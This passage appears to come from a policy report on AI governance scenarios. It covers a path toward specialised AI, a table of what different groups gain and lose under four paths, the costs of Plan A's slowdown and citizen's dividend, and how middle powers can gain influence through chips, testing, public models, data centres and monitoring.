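Public or legal resistance could break up the market for general AI without any treaty. For example, a general agent might cause a deadly accident, courts might hold its developer liable, and insurers might refuse to cover similar systems. Companies would then sell separate tools for medicine, translation or logistics. Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention as a precedent how the American public turned against nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Opposition to nuclear power had begun before the accident, so one AI disaster might not turn the public against general AI unless people already had grievances.

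An early sign of this change would be investment moving from ever-larger training runs to products for particular industries. Companies would also remove general functions in countries where liability was high. Governments might grant more exemptions to narrow systems, like the one for recommender systems in the November chip rule.

CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, includes a similar future called "Plateau", in which AI remains useful but narrow and smaller local models give Europe an opportunity. "Balancing Act" also has weaker AI, but countries cooperate less and suffer more cyberattacks, so specialisation doesn't guarantee a peaceful or open world.

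Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect unprecedented changes to society even if AI capability stays at its 2026 level, because businesses would still be learning to use the AI they already had. Kokotajlo compares the likely effect over 20 years to that of the internet.

This path would be hard to sustain because each country would have to resist separately. Users could use foreign general models online or run copies they had already downloaded, and a company could connect many specialised services until they worked much like one general system. Public resistance is also likely to be strongest in democracies, which could leave general AI to undemocratic governments.

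### What each group gains and loses

In the table, a plus marks a likely gain and a minus a likely loss. The entries are judgements based on the four paths.

| Group | Open competition | National project | Negotiated slowdown | Specialised systems | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | + Large markets<br>− Falling prices | + State money and protection<br>− Independence | + Time for safety research<br>− Lead and trade secrets | + Sales of narrow tools<br>− Most valuable product | Research, releases, lobbying |
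| Smaller and open-weight developers | + Models to build on<br>− Higher cost of keeping up | + Markets the state neglects<br>− Chips and new methods | + Access to research methods<br>− Right to publish frontier weights | + Many specialist markets<br>− New general models to adapt | Open weights, outside testing |
| United States | + Growth and revenue<br>− Control over who gets AI | + Military power<br>− Trust of allies and rivals | + Lower risk of disaster<br>− Much of its lead | + Fewer dangerous agents<br>− Lead, if China continues | Chips, law, public spending |
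| China | + Published work to learn from<br>− Top position | + Central control<br>− Foreign research | + Time to catch up<br>− Military secrecy | + Wide industrial use<br>− Frontier exports | Chips, adoption, joining a deal |
| Middle powers | + Choice of supplier<br>− Talent and tax revenue | + Protection, if allied<br>− Access, if not | + Jobs and shared benefits<br>− Say over the terms | + Room for local firms<br>− Some scientific gains | Supply chains, sites, testing |
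| Poorer countries | + Cheap models<br>− Outsourced office jobs | + Aid from a patron<br>− Free access | + Possible income share<br>− Say over the terms | + Tools for local needs<br>− Cheap general models | Joint purchasing, UN votes |
| Workers | + Better tools<br>− Bargaining power | + Some defence jobs<br>− Warning of changes | + Time and income support<br>− Most paid work, under Plan A | + Slower replacement<br>− Some wage growth | Votes, contracts, strikes |
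| General public | + Cheap services<br>− Protection from misuse | + Stronger cyber defence<br>− Democratic oversight | + Safety and information<br>− Some benefits, for a time | + More human control<br>− Some medical advances | Votes, permits, lawsuits |

Under a slowdown, these groups' interests would differ most clearly over open weights. In the planners' default forecast, AI goes from beating the best experts to superintelligence in two months, so a hidden project that downloaded expert-level weights could quickly become dangerous. But a ban on publishing such weights would hurt the small developers and poorer countries that rely on open models. Plan A offers other countries access to AI through monitored data centres. Those countries would have to trust that neither great power would threaten to cut off access, and the June 2026 order gives them reason to doubt that.

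Great powers and the countries that host their data centres would also share the risks unequally. Plan A would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia because their owners would struggle to defend them there. The hosts would get payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy, but if the deal failed, soldiers might rush to seize the data centres on the hosts' territory. Countries that accept this role should therefore ask for a vote on when the deal's punishment applies. Plan A currently treats countries other than the United States and China as observers with little real voting power.

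For American workers, the hardest choice is between a job and an income that depends on the government. Plan A has only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036 or 2037. A "citizen's dividend" starts at $25,000 per person a year in 2033 and rises to $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. For 340 million people, the first payment alone would cost

340 million × $25,000 = $8.5 trillion a year

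That is more than the 2025 US federal budget of about $7 trillion. The dividend is affordable only if AI makes the economy grow as fast as the planners expect. People without jobs also could not strike if a later government reduced the dividend.

How soon workers will face this choice is very uncertain. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey with a median forecast of 2047 for machines that can outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. Workers have decades in which to negotiate the change if the survey is right, but about ten years if Kokotajlo is right.

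This conflict may be worst for workers in poorer countries. If AI replaces call-centre staff in Manila, they lose their wages, while most of the profit and the tax on it may go to other countries. An American dividend would not help them. Plan A promises other countries a share of the wealth, but that share would depend on the great powers' goodwill. The UN's trade and development agency reported in 2025 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of the major international initiatives on AI governance.

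### What middle powers can do

Middle powers such as Canada, the Netherlands and South Korea can't easily match the largest American and Chinese developers, but they have money, skilled people or products that the great powers need. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments lay the groundwork for an agreement now if the leading AI powers won't. Several countries have already taken steps that could increase their influence.

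The Netherlands has the strongest position in the chip supply chain because ASML is based there. In September 2024, the Dutch government took over export licensing for two of ASML's older chipmaking machines from the United States, which gave it more say over a policy Washington had started. A year later, it issued an order giving it control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November 2025. A middle power that uses supply chains as leverage therefore needs stocks or allies to withstand retaliation.

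Testing gives middle powers influence because developers and other governments need trustworthy results. Britain's AI Security Institute produced some of the best public evidence on cyber capabilities, but Anthropic's reported refusal to submit its newest model showed how little a testing body can do without legal powers. The European Union has legal powers and a large market. Smaller countries could combine their technical staff and make access to their markets depend on shared tests. They already have a forum for this in the international network of AI safety institutes, which Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and others joined in November 2024.

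Countries can also build public models that are good enough for schools, hospitals and government offices. In September 2025, Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and used 15 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb of six operations per weight and token gives

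6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about twice the training compute of DeepSeek's V3, though Apertus was not a frontier model. A public model of this kind can't replace the best commercial ones, but it protects essential services if a foreign supplier withdraws, and building one trains local engineers. It would be useful on any of the four paths.

Hosting data centres is a riskier way to gain access to AI. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A host can ask for computing time, jobs and investment, but it depends on American chips. The November 2026 rule, for example, made it harder for data centres in Malaysia to get these chips. A host should negotiate guaranteed computing time for its own universities and hospitals before construction begins, when it has the most bargaining power.

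Middle powers may be most useful to a slowdown as neutral ground. In April 2025, Singapore brought together researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions, who published shared priorities for AI safety research. A similar group could develop devices to monitor data centres, test them at sites in several countries and train inspectors whom both great powers would accept. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. If governments start that work only after Washington and Beijing agree to slow down, the agreement will begin without a reliable way to check compliance.
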